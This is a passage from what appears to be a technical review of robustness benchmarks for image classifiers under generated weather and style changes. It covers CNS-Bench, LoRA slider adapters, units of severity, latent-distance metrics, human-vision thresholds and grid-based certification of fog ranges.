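*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from a real photograph instead. One network captions it, and a language model changes a single phrase in the caption, for example by adding "during a thunderstorm". The diffusion model then edits the photograph to match. To preserve the rest of the scene, it first reconstructs a noise pattern that leads back to the photograph. It then repeats the denoising with the new caption, while copying some of its internal maps of the image from the run that reproduces the original. Large changes, such as new weather, look convincing only if these maps are copied for fewer steps, which preserves less of the original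 scene.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated the images in *ImageNet-D* by combining 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, labelled about 94 to 96% of the generated images correctly, compared with 75% of real ImageNet photographs. The researchers then kept only the 4,835 images that several networks had misclassified but people could still recognise. A ResNet-101 not used in the selection classified 12.6% of these correctly. This low score shows that different networks fail on the same images, but it doesn't measure how often a network fails on generated images in general.

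### An adapter with a strength setting

Gandikota and colleagues found a way to vary the strength of a change while leaving the prompt alone. They add an adapter to the diffusion model, which is a small set of extra weights that represents one change, such as making a person look older. If W₀ is the weight matrix of one layer, the adapted layer uses

W = W₀ + s·PQ,

where P and Q are two narrow matrices and s is the strength. Researchers call this low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but if P has four columns and Q four rows, the adapter has only 8,000. Gandikota and colleagues report that training without this restriction made the edits less precise and the images worse.

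To train the adapter, they use the model's own reactions to words. Let n(X, c) be the noise that the original network predicts in a noisy image X under prompt c. For an age adapter, c is "person", c₊ is "old person" and c₋ is "young person". The training target is

n(X, c) + λ·[n(X, c₊) − n(X, c₋)],

where λ is a fixed weight. The bracket contains the difference that "old" rather than "young" makes to the prediction. The adapted network receives only the word "person" and has to match this target, so the adapter learns to make the change that the extra words would have made. Afterwards, the user can set s to any value without retraining. A single pair of prompts may also pick up unwanted changes, such as a different race along with a different age. Gandikota and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with several races named in both prompts.

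### How CNS-Bench generates its images

Dünkel and colleagues used this editing method to build CNS-Bench, a test for classifiers that covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 conditions. Six conditions are weather or airborne particles (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm), and eight are styles such as cartoon, painting and tattoo.

First, they learned a word for each class by textual inversion, as Vendrow and colleagues had done. A ResNet-50 reached 74% accuracy on images generated with these words and no added condition, compared with 68% when the prompt used the ordinary class name.

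Next, they trained a separate adapter for each of the 1,400 combinations of class and condition, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. The two training prompts name the class alone and the class in the condition. Separate adapters let snow look different on a hen and on a school bus, but they may also learn whatever else tends to appear with snow in pictures of hens. The published training formula adds the two noise predictions without subtracting anything, which would roughly double the predicted noise. The code presumably subtracts a neutral prediction, as Gandikota and colleagues do.

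They then generated each picture at s = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 from the same seed. The adapter is active only for the last 75% of the denoising steps, so with 100 steps, the six runs are identical for the first 25, when most of the layout is set. From step 26, the adapter changes the weights by an amount proportional to s, and the images begin to differ.

In the earlier notation, x is the generated picture at s = 0, and the semantic direction is the path G(x, s) as s rises to 2.5. Unlike the fog and rain generators, this one doesn't start from a photograph. Its severity s is a multiplier on network weights and has no physical unit. When Dünkel and colleagues raised s by 0.5, the condition as measured by CLIP became stronger in only 73% of cases.

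### Removing images that no longer show the object

At high values of s, the adapter can destroy the object as well as change the weather. Dünkel and colleagues studied this on snow and cartoon images, after discarding seeds that already looked wrong at s = 0. They accepted the easy images automatically, and graduate students labelled about 2,700 difficult ones. The share of all images that still showed their class fell from 98% at s = 1 to 71% at s = 2.5. Without a filter, many apparent classifier errors would therefore be generator errors.

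Earlier benchmarks filtered out such out-of-class images with CLIP, which scored how well each image matched a caption naming the class. Dünkel and colleagues combined four checks and removed any image that failed at least two. Two checks compare the image with captions, one naming the class alone and the other naming the class in the condition. The other two compare the image with the unchanged image from the same seed, one using CLIP's internal features and the other using DINOv2's.

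| Filter | Out-of-class images removed | Valid images removed by mistake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four checks | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The middle column matters most for testing because the valid images that the CLIP filter removes tend to be difficult, and removing them makes classifiers look more robust than they are. The four-check filter brought a ResNet-50's accuracy curve closer to the curve for the human-labelled images. The human labels cover only snow and cartoon style, so the filter may work less well for fog or sandstorms.

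Fifty seeds per class and condition gave 420,000 images, of which 192,168 passed, or 32,028 at each value of s. In a final check of 300 random images, people judged three (1%) to be out of class. If such errors occur mainly at the highest severity, they could make up to 6% of the images there. Classifiers lose 5 to 19 points at that severity, so these errors could distort close comparisons.

Dünkel and colleagues evaluate classifiers only on seeds for which all six images are valid. If heavy snow hides the object at s = 2.5, they also drop the milder versions of that scene. This lets them compare the same scenes at every severity, but probably leaves out many scenes where snow would do the most harm.

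### What the classifiers' results show

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows five of similar size, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the 14 conditions. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT and DeiT3 are transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. VMamba is a state-space model, which processes the patches in sequence. The last column gives Hendrycks and Dietterich's AlexNet-based score, in the version that subtracts each network's error on unchanged images. AlexNet scores 1, and lower is better.

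| Network | s = 0 | s = 1.5 | s = 2.5 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 85 | 73 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 82 | 69 | 0.926 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 89 | 79 | 0.686 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 88 | 79 | 0.610 |
| VMamba-B | 91 | 89 | 80 | 0.574 |

VMamba is the most robust by relative error, followed by DeiT3. ConvNeXt is at least as accurate as DeiT3 at every severity, and its relative error is worse only because its accuracy starts two points higher and ends at the same level. When Dünkel and colleagues used a different method to correct for each network's accuracy on unchanged images, ConvNeXt ranked above DeiT3. Someone choosing a network for a foggy road would care more about its accuracy in fog than about how much accuracy it had lost.

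Larger networks also lost less accuracy. Within the DeiT3 family, relative error fell from 0.747 for the smallest model to 0.582 for the largest. According to the supplement, this gain comes from higher accuracy on unchanged images rather than from size itself.

The comparison of pre-training methods uses one transformer design, ViT-B. Ordinary supervised training on ImageNet gave a relative error of 0.926, and supervised pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet gave 0.722. Three self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images before the final training with labels, gave 0.732 (MAE), 0.669 (MoCo v3) and 0.636 (DINO). However, the supplement lists 0.676 for DINO, which would make MoCo v3's error the lowest.

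Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pre-training helps more than additional labelled data, although MAE did slightly worse than the model trained on the larger labelled set. The supervised baseline was also weak. DeiT3-B, a transformer of similar size, uses a more modern supervised training recipe and no extra data. Its error of 0.610 is lower than that of all three self-supervised networks.

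The ranking of architectures also changed with severity. In painting style, ViT lost less accuracy than the others at low s and more at high s, so a test at only one severity would have missed the change.

Networks failed on gradually more images as snow increased, whereas with cartoon style, failures rose sharply at around s = 1.5. One reason may be that ImageNet has a "comic book" class, so a network may give that label to a cartoon goose. The sharp rise would then be partly due to the set of available labels.

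All the averages in this comparison include eight styles and only six kinds of weather or dust, so a network that handles tattoos and paintings well can have a high average without being especially good in fog.

### The comparison with real weather photographs

OOD-CV contains photographs of ten kinds of object and groups its test photographs by what is unusual about them, such as the weather. Dünkel and colleagues used it to compare generated weather with real weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on its 8,627 training photographs and tested the model on the real weather photographs and on generated images of the same ten classes in snow, rain and fog. For the generated images, they raised s as high as 3 and kept the adapter active for 85% of the denoising steps.

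Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to s = 1.5 and began to fall at s = 2, with the largest drop in fog. It never fell as low as it did on the real photographs.

| Weather in the real photographs | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |
| All | 500 | 68.4% |

The fog figure has a standard error of about 10 points because there are only 24 foggy photographs. The labels for snow, rain and fog also come from CLIP, because OOD-CV records only "weather".

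Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs. Some objects are partly hidden or cut off by the frame, and image size, quality and noise vary, so a classifier may fail for reasons unrelated to the snow. On this view, the generated images isolate the effect of snow better because little except the weather changes.

The generated weather may also be too mild. In a separate user study on the main benchmark, people could clearly identify the condition in only 24% of images at s = 1 and 49% at s = 1.5, which could largely explain why accuracy hardly changed up to that point. The share rose to 76% at s = 2 and 84% at s = 2.5, but a picture can be recognisably snowy without the snow hiding much of the object. The method may also limit how severe the weather can become, because the adapter starts only after most of the layout has formed, and a layout that suits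 a clear day may leave little room for deep drifts. Prabhu and colleagues had to preserve less of the original image when changing the weather, which is consistent with this explanation.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and the published accuracies don't show how much each contributes. Accuracy on clear-weather photographs with the same cropping, noise and image quality as the snowy ones would help measure this. If it were also near 70%, the weather would not be the main cause of the gap.

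Another experiment gives some support to the generated styles. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a mix of their generated images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, rose from 27% to 38%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by two percentage points. ImageNet-R doesn't test weather, so this result offers little evidence about the generated fog or snow.

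### Searching for causes instead of severity

In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) use a newer image editor to find which changes make a network fail. They start from a written requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. They then list features that should make no difference, such as the other vehicle's colour, and arrange them in a tree from general to specific. For each feature, the editor edits each of 100 images ten times, following a text instruction to leave everything else unchanged.

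A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, compares each failed image with its original and describes what changed. The program groups similar descriptions and tests the most common ones separately in the next round. In one case it found that teal vehicles caused failures, although nobody had put teal on the list. A colour can be common among the failures simply because the editor uses it often, so the second round checks whether the colour causes them.

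In the driving test, green vehicles led to failures in 39.7% of cases and blue ones in 11.3%. Under two other driving requirements, changes in lighting caused failures in 19.2% and 29.1% of cases. Mozumder and colleagues also tested a network that detects large rocks in photographs from Mars rovers. Dust storms made it fail in 2.4% of cases, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures. Of all the tests they report, 16.3% revealed a failure.

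An edited image is a fair test only if the requirement still applies to it. According to automatic checks, it did in 93.4% of images. Some of the failures may be checker errors, since the checkers for the driving and campus-rover images are only about 95% accurate and manual inspection suggested that they were too strict. One of the two lighting results is harder to interpret. The rule is that the car should accelerate at a green light, but the light is not clearly visible in some of the original images, so a car that doesn't accelerate in those scenes may not be making a mistake.

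SeFaR has no severity scale. It doesn't control the density of the dust storm that the editor adds, so the 2.4% failure rate doesn't show whether the network would work in a thicker one. The tree makes the tests more specific by adding detail to the description, as in "green truck", but it doesn't make any condition more severe.

### Other recent weather tests and editors

Several recent datasets set the severity of weather partly or wholly by formula, even where diffusion models are available. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026), a test for vision-language models, has light, moderate and heavy fog, rain and snow. Its three fog levels use values of β from 0.32 to 2.0. If these were per metre, visibility would be less than 10 metres, so they probably apply to rescaled depth. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) combines the two approaches. A text-guided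 diffusion editor makes the sky overcast, and a particle program then draws the rain. The heavy version adds more particles and a denser veil to the light one without running the diffusion model again.

*FlyAwareV2* (2025), which describes a dataset of drone images, gives one reason for this caution: diffusion models often alter the structure of a scene, so labels drawn on the original image no longer fit. The dataset's fog comes from a physical formula instead.

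Research on image editing is also improving control over the strength of an edit. *FlowSlider* (2026) edits real photographs at five strengths without training an adapter, and its tests include weather changes. *UniSlider* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 300 edits that checks whether strength zero returns the original photograph, whether the change always grows with strength, and whether equal steps in strength produce changes that look equally large. A generator that passed these checks could start from real photographs, which CNS-Bench doesn't do. So far, these benchmarks score only the editors, not the classifiers that might be tested with them.

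## What distance means along one semantic direction

A tester can see which of two photographs of the same street has thicker fog, but needs a unit to say how much thicker it is, to average a classifier's accuracy over a range of fog, or to claim that the classifier is more robust to fog than to rain. Generators use very different units for severity, including the attenuation coefficient β, millimetres of rain per hour, standard deviations of a latent code and multiples of an adapter's weights. The choice of unit can change which of two classifiers appears more robust.

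### What each measure holds fixed

Each measure in the table gives a different meaning to the claim that two changed images are equally far from their originals.

| Measure | Two changes are equally large if |
|---|---|
| Physical unit (β, visibility, mm per hour) | the weather in both scenes is the same |
| Latent radius | both latent codes lie the same number of standard deviations from the centre |
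| Adapter scale | the generator used the same multiple of the adapter's weights |
| Pixel distance | the p-norm of the difference from the original is the same |
| Path length | both images moved equally far through pixel space as the condition grew |
| Perceptual distance | a model of human judgement rates both as equally different from the originals |
| Loss of human accuracy | people make the same number of extra mistakes on both |
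| Rarity | weather at least this bad occurs equally often where the system will operate |

Path length adds up the small changes in the image along the way. If s is the severity, a small step ds moves the image by about ‖∂G/∂s‖₂·ds, so the length is

L = ∫ ‖∂G/∂s‖₂ ds.

For a generator with several parameters, let J be the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every parameter. A small step dδ has length √(dδᵀJᵀJ dδ), measured in pixel distance. Mathematicians call JᵀJ the pullback metric because it carries pixel distance back to the nuisance space.

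Uniform fog moves an image in a straight line towards pale grey, so path length and 2-norm pixel distance are equal. Street fog bends the path because distant objects fade before near ones. For example, two pixels of brightness 0.1 might show objects at 10 and 200 metres respectively, in fog of brightness 0.9. From clear air to a complete white-out, the straight-line distance is 1.13 and the path is about 1.47 long. The path length is the same whether the tester steps through it in β or in visibility. But it still measures pixel changes, so a large patch of sky counts for more than a small road sign.

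Perceptual distances are meant to correct for this. LPIPS, from 2018, passes both images through a trained network and compares the internal features it produces, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. DreamSim, from 2023, works in a similar way but uses judgements about whole pictures, so layout and content matter more. Neither was fitted to data on how hard an object is to recognise in fog. Both rely on neural networks, which may miss the same things as the classifier under test.

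### Five fogs in several units

The next table shows how five densities of fog affect a dark object 50 metres away. The object has brightness 0.1 and the fog has brightness 0.9. By Koschmieder's law, the object's pixels shift by 0.8·(1 − t) and its remaining contrast with the fog is 0.8·t, where t = exp(−50β). The fourth column gives this contrast on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

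| β (per metre) | Visibility | Pixel shift | Contrast left, in levels | ln t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.31 | 124 | −0.5 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.51 | 75 | −1.0 |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 0.62 | 46 | −1.5 |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 0.76 | 10 | −3.0 |
| 0.12 | 25 m | 0.80 | 0.5 | −6.0 |

The pixel shift saturates because it cannot exceed 0.8. Between the last two rows, the fog becomes twice as dense, but the shift grows by only 0.04. Over the same step, the contrast falls from 10 levels to half a level, so rounding may erase the object from the file. Pixel distance therefore changes most between clear air and β = 0.01, where the object is still easy to see, and hardly changes where the object disappears.

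The logarithm of the contrast falls linearly with β, by 0.5 for every 0.01. Equal steps in β therefore multiply the contrast by equal factors, which makes β a natural scale if recognition depends on relative contrast. A visibility scale places thin fogs farther apart than dense ones, with a drop of 150 metres between the first two rows and 25 metres between the last two.

These columns describe a single object because contrast and pixel shift differ between objects, while β and visibility apply to the whole photograph. The logarithm of contrast has slope −r in β, so an object at 10 metres keeps 30% of its contrast even in the thickest fog.

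### What survives a change of unit

Converting β to visibility does not change the order of the fogs from thinnest to thickest, so an image that fails before another on one scale also fails before it on the other. The classifier's accuracy in a particular fog and its worst-case accuracy over a fixed range stay the same, because the test contains the same pictures. For an odd number of images, converting the median β at failure gives the median visibility at failure.

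Gaps, averages and slopes depend on whether distance is measured in β or in visibility. Suppose one image fails at β = 0.01 and another at β = 0.05. Their average failure point is β = 0.03, which is a visibility of 100 metres. In visibility, the same two failures occur at 300 and 60 metres, and the average is 180 metres. A slope such as "accuracy falls by ten points per step" also depends on the unit, because steps that are equal in β are unequal in visibility.

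Even the order of failures stays the same only if the conversion is the same for every image, and the conversion to pixel distance varies between images. Suppose two signs have brightness 0.1, one at 100 metres and the other at 20 metres. A classifier starts to miss the distant sign at density β = 0.02 and the near sign at β = 0.03, so the distant sign fails first by density. At those densities, the distant sign's pixels have shifted by 0.69 and the near sign's by 0.36, so the near sign fails first by pixel distance.

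### Two classifiers that change places

Suppose classifier A is correct on 95% of images when visibility is above 100 metres and on 40% when it is below. Classifier B is correct on 80% above 100 metres and on 60% below. The table gives their average accuracy when severities are spaced evenly in different units over the same range of fog, from β = 0.01 to β = 0.12.

| Evenly spaced in | Share of the test above 100 m | A | B |
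|---|---|---|---|
| β | 18% | 50 | 64 |
| Visibility | 73% | 80 | 75 |
| Logarithm of β | 44% | 64 | 69 |
| Pixel shift of an object at 50 m | 63% | 75 | 73 |
| Pixel shift of an object at 20 m | 37% | 60 | 67 |

B scores 14 points higher than A in the first row, but A scores 5 points higher in the second, although the classifiers and the range of fog are the same. A scores higher whenever more than 57% of the test has a visibility above 100 metres. With pixel shift, which classifier scores higher depends on which object the tester measures. A logarithmic scale gives the same average for β and visibility, because their logarithms differ only in sign and by a constant, but it isn't necessarily the right scale for either classifier's intended use.

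More than half of the β range lies between 0.06 and 0.12, where an object at 50 metres is nearly or completely invisible. Ending the range at 0.06 would be more reasonable, but the result would still reverse. B would win by 68 to 62 in β, and A would win by 84 to 76 in visibility.

An average over fog levels does not depend on the unit if its weights are chosen independently of the scale. Spacing the levels evenly in β has the side effect of giving each metre of visibility a weight proportional to 1/V², where V is the visibility. Weather records could instead supply the weights, as the share of hours in which each level of fog occurs. That share is the same whether the records give β or visibility.

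In a region where visibility is above 100 metres in 70% of the foggy hours in this range, A averages 78.5% and B 74%. On a mountain pass where the share is 40%, A averages 62% and B 68%. Which classifier is better therefore depends on where it will be used, and this reflects a real difference in fog conditions, not the choice of unit.

### Latent radii as percentiles

Wong and Kolter use percentiles to choose radii smaller than that of the full set. For each held-out pair, they encode the changed image x̃ and measure how far its code lies from the centre of the clean image's set:

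‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖₂.

Here μ(x, x̃) is the encoder's mean, and μ(x) and σ(x) are again the prior's mean and spread. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, a quarter of these distances are at most 2.7, half are at most 3.9, and three quarters are at most 10.2. On the lighting photographs, half are at most 7.35, three quarters are at most 8.81, and the largest is 17.

A distance of 10.2 standard deviations is short in a space with about 500 latent coordinates, where a random code typically lies about 22 standard deviations from the centre, though it would be almost impossible for a single normal variable. The raw distance is therefore hard to interpret without the percentile, which is the share of the collected changes that the ball covers.

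That share depends on what the researchers collected. In the CIFAR-10 set, where every corruption has the same severity, Wong and Kolter found that each type occupies its own range of distances. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. Increasing the radius from 3.9 to 10.2 therefore mostly adds new kinds of corruption and does not make a given kind, such as fog, more severe. A collection with more foggy images would also have different percentiles.

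A radius also has no fixed meaning across generators. For the lighting photographs, Wong and Kolter trained a generator at a low resolution and then fine-tuned it at two higher ones. The radius needed to cover the validation pairs was 17 at the lowest resolution, 25 at the middle one and 21 at the highest, even though the lamps and rooms were the same. At the highest resolution, they put more weight on the KL divergence to keep the samples looking reasonable.

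The division by σ(x) creates a similar problem within a single generator. Suppose one latent coordinate z controls fog, with β = 0.01·z, and μ(x) is zero. If σ is 1 for one photograph and 3 for another, a radius of 2 allows fog up to β = 0.02 in the first (a visibility of 150 metres) and β = 0.06 in the second (50 metres). Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, point out that the same bound therefore has a different relative size for different images and generators.

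For CIFAR-10, the network's design keeps the variance between 0.001 and 10, so σ could differ by up to a factor of 100 between two images. Wong and Kolter report that training settles within these limits, but they don't report how much σ varies in practice.

σ(x) is the generator's estimate of how much a particular image is likely to vary, so scaling each image separately makes the radius measure how surprising a change is for that image. This is useful for sampling plausible training images, but a tester who wants to add the same amount of fog to every photograph needs an unscaled unit.

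### Distance as the likelihood of noise

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, derive a latent distance from a model of random noise. They use a separate generator for each class, with latent codes that follow a standard normal distribution. They change a code l as follows:

l′ = (l + ε·u) / √(1 + ε²),

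where u is standard normal noise and ε sets its strength. Without the division, the codes would spread out, and the generator would receive many that were rare in its training. With it, l′ has the same distribution as l.

In this model, l shrinks to l/√(1 + ε²) and then a normal perturbation Δl is added. The likelihood of Δl depends only on its 2-norm and falls as the norm grows, which justifies using the 2-norm as the distance. Buzhinsky and colleagues divide the norm by √n, where n is the number of latent coordinates, so that a standard normal vector has a length of about 1 whatever n is.

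A gradient search then looks for the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier fail. Two metrics average the length of this perturbation over many images, and two others give the share of images for which the length exceeds a chosen bound. In each pair, one metric uses images generated from random codes and the other uses the generator's reconstructions of real photographs.

Buzhinsky and colleagues tested five small networks that predict gender from photographs of faces. The last column gives the average latent distance for reconstructed photographs at ε = 0.5.

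| Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel distance to failure | Latent distance to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.080 |
| Several passes | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| With ordinary augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.091 |
| With pixel noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| With augmentation and noise | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.083 |

Training with pixel noise made the average pixel distance about three and a half times as long as in the network trained for several passes, but barely changed the latent distance. Latent distance rose with clean accuracy, and the two least accurate networks had the shortest distances. Pixel robustness also showed no benefit for latent robustness on photographs of bedrooms and churches, but on handwritten digits the two increased together.

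For faces and scenes, the noise-trained networks' latent failures were no further away in latent space, but the corresponding images had changed more in pixels and looked more different from the originals. The comparison between networks therefore depends on how distance is measured.

This latent scale starts at the shrunken code, where the search begins, rather than at the original photograph. The shrunken code is 11% shorter than l at ε = 0.5 and 29% shorter at ε = 1, and shrinking moves the picture towards an average member of its class. The choice of ε also affects close rankings. On faces, the noise-trained network ranked second and the network with ordinary augmentation ranked third at ε = 0.5, but they swapped places at ε = 1.

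About half of the shortest perturbations found for faces at ε = 0.5 produced visible artefacts, so some of these distances may reflect weaknesses in the generator. The pictures were better at ε = 1. Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect search overestimates the distance to failure. The metrics summarise resistance to all variation in the latent space at once, with no separate value for lighting or fog.

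### Limits taken from human vision

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human performance to decide how far a test should go. Their reason for not using a transformation's own parameter is that its effect depends on the picture. Brightening a dark photograph can make an object easier to see, while the same setting can wash out a bright one. They measure the visual change by

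Δᵥ = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

where x′ is the changed image and VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. VIF is 1 for a perfect copy. They set Δᵥ to zero if a second measure finds the change invisible or if VIF rises above 1, which indicates a better-looking image.

About 2,000 people then saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each of eight transformations, and five people labelled each image. They sorted the pairs by Δᵥ and looked for two thresholds. The first is where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. The second is where the difference between people's answers to the changed images and to the originals becomes significantly larger than it is after minimal changes. The table shows four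 of the results for ImageNet photographs.

| Transformation | Accuracy falls at | Answers change at |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Lower or higher contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The thresholds in each column differ, so Δᵥ does not measure difficulty on a common scale. People tolerated about twice as much measured change from blur as from colour jitter, which means that a tester who set both to the same Δᵥ would not make them equally hard for people.

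The thresholds also depend on the images. For frost, the accuracy threshold was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, whose small images already look blurred. Hu and colleagues therefore advise against transferring a threshold to a different kind of image. They did not test fog or rain. VIF suits changes that resemble local dimming plus noise, so it probably suits fog better than falling raindrops or settled snow.

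The threshold depends partly on the procedure. A larger experiment can detect a smaller drop in accuracy, so collecting more answers would tend to lower the threshold. The short viewing time probably lowers it too, since a driver approaching a sign can look for much longer than 200 milliseconds.

Within the human limit, Hu and colleagues sample the transformation's parameters evenly and require the average accuracy to be at least as high as on the original images. This average depends on the parameter's unit, as in the example with A and B, even though the limit doesn't. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sampling evenly may not suit every deployment, since heavy snow matters less for cars in tropical regions.

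None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some came close. In frost, for example, ResNet-50 needed 99.57% on the car task and reached 99.07%. The mix of severities also affected the ranking. One network was the most accurate of seven on the CIFAR-10 benchmark's JPEG-compressed images but came fifth when the test covered the human-tolerated range.

### What a failure point leaves out

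Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point as the smallest adapter scale at which a classifier mislabels a given picture. Suppose we use fog density β as the scale instead, and a classifier recognises a sign at β = 0.01, mislabels it at 0.02, recognises it again at 0.03 and mislabels it at 0.06 and 0.12. A second classifier recognises the sign at 0.01 and mislabels it at the other four densities. Both have a failure point of 0.02, although the second fails at more densities.

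If the tester had skipped 0.02, the first classifier's failure point would have been 0.06. A test with fixed steps therefore gives only an upper bound on the true failure point. CNS-Bench uses steps of 0.5, so if a classifier is first seen to fail at 1.5, its true failure point could be anywhere above 1 and up to 1.5, or between two earlier steps where it answered correctly.

Such recoveries do occur. Dünkel and colleagues found that the accuracy of one version of CLIP rose from 87 to 88%, after rounding, between s = 0 and s = 0.5. Since the benchmark contains the same scenes at every scale, CLIP must have mislabelled some scenes without the added condition and labelled them correctly with a little of it.

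Their description of the failure-point histogram doesn't quite match their definition. They write that each bar counts the images misclassified at that scale. Taken literally, this would count an image again at every later scale where it was still misclassified, so the histogram would show the error rate at each scale instead of the number of first failures.

Averaging failure points can also mislead, because some pictures never fail within the tested range. Suppose network C fails at scale 1 on 10 of 100 pictures and never on the other 90, while network D fails at scale 2 on all 100. Averaging only the observed failures gives 1 for C and 2 for D, which makes D look better. Reporting the share of pictures that have failed by each scale avoids this mistake.

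The far end of a direction creates the opposite problem, because a wrong label there may not be a failure. At β = 0.12, the dark object at 50 metres differs from the fog by half a brightness level, so a classifier that still labels it correctly must be guessing or using other parts of the picture.

The range should therefore end before people can no longer recognise the object, but that point varies between photographs. An identical object 10 metres away is still easy to see in the same fog. A single limit on β for all photographs will either exclude fog in which people can still recognise nearby objects or include fog in which nobody could recognise distant ones. Setting a separate limit for each photograph from human judgements would solve this, but it would require much more labelling.

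### When fog and rain are equally severe

One way to match fog with rain is by visibility. Rain of 200 mm per hour corresponds roughly to fog with β = 0.01 under Halder and colleagues' formula. This match leaves out streaks and wet roads, which may do more harm than the reduced visibility of distant objects.

Matching rain to fog by rarity gives a different result. Rain this heavy is usually brief outside the tropics, whereas fog with a visibility of 300 metres can cover a valley for a whole winter morning, so rain as rare as this fog would be much lighter. Structural similarity, which Kar and colleagues used to match their fog to ImageNet-C's, would give a third result. It treats a change in the sky much like a change on the object the classifier has to recognise.

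Matching by human accuracy comes closest to the usual meaning of "equally difficult". A tester could find the fog density and the rainfall rate at which people make, say, five more mistakes per hundred images than in clear weather, and compare the classifier's accuracy at those two points. If the classifier lost 5 points in the rain and 30 in the fog, the difference could not be explained by the fog images being harder for people. The match would hold only for that task and viewing time, and each condition would require a human experiment.

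### Which measure suits which purpose

A safety requirement has to keep its meaning after someone retrains the generator. A requirement stated in terms of visibility does this, such as "Recognise a stop sign 50 metres away whenever visibility is at least 100 metres", and a roadside instrument can check whether the condition applies. A retrained generator may produce different fog at the same latent radius or adapter scale, so these are unsuitable for stating the requirement. Pixel distance is reproducible, but an engineer cannot get it from a weather report, and it barely distinguishes the thickest fogs.

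Physical units have weaknesses too. A visibility of 100 metres doesn't specify whether it is day or night or how strongly the sign stands out in clear air, so a requirement has to state these conditions separately. It also needs an upper limit on severity. A limit based on human performance doesn't require the classifier to recognize signs that people can't see, but it may be too lenient where people drive badly. A limit based on rarity, such as the fog that occurs in 1% of hours, shows how often the system would have to stop working, but it changes if the manufacturer sells the same car in another region.

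The unit may not matter for ranking models on the same images. If one classifier is at least as accurate as another at every severity, its average accuracy is at least as high under every weighting. An adapter scale is then good enough, even though it has no physical meaning, and so is a latent radius, provided both classifiers are tested with the same generator. The unit matters only when the accuracy curves cross, as they do for A and B. A tester can then publish both curves and the point where they cross, or weight the severities using weather records for the place where the system will run.

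Path length and perceptual distance are more useful for planning such a test than for scoring it. They can reveal a large jump between two neighbouring severities, where the test might miss a failure and recovery. For fog, spacing the severities by path length alone would place few tests in the thick fog where objects lose their last visible contrast. Adding severities at equal steps in β would cover that part of the range.

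The right way to compare conditions depends on the purpose of the comparison. An operator who wants to know whether fog or rain will cause more failures in a year needs to know how often each severity occurs and how often the classifier fails at it. A developer looking for abilities that people have and the classifier lacks needs to compare fog and rain at severities where people are equally accurate. If the system will run where fog is rare, fog could be the developer's highest priority but the operator's lowest.

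## Finding failures over a semantic range, or proving there are none

A requirement such as "recognise this stop sign whenever visibility is at least 100 metres" covers infinitely many fog densities, from β = 0 to β = 0.03. A tester can test the classifier on only finitely many of them, and a failure may lie between two densities that both passed. The tester can rule out such failures if the fog has only one or two parameters and there is a known limit on how fast the classifier's output can change as those parameters vary.

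### Clearing a range with a grid

The margin is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Let δ run from 0 in clear air to 1 at β = 0.03, and suppose that the margin changes by at most L per unit of δ. The tester divides the range into cells of width h and runs the classifier at the midpoint of each cell. Every point in a cell is within h/2 of the midpoint. If the midpoint has margin m, the margin anywhere in the cell is therefore at least

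m − L·h/2.

If m is greater than L·h/2, the classifier is correct throughout the cell, including at densities nobody tested.

With L = 20 and a margin of 0.6 at every midpoint, a cell can be almost 0.06 wide, so 17 runs clear the whole range. The tester can often use fewer runs by starting with wide cells and splitting only those that don't clear. A midpoint margin of 3, for example, clears a cell 0.3 wide.

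Each additional parameter multiplies the number of runs by 17:

| Parameters | Runs per photograph |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 289 |
| 4 | 83,521 |
| 8 | about 7 billion |

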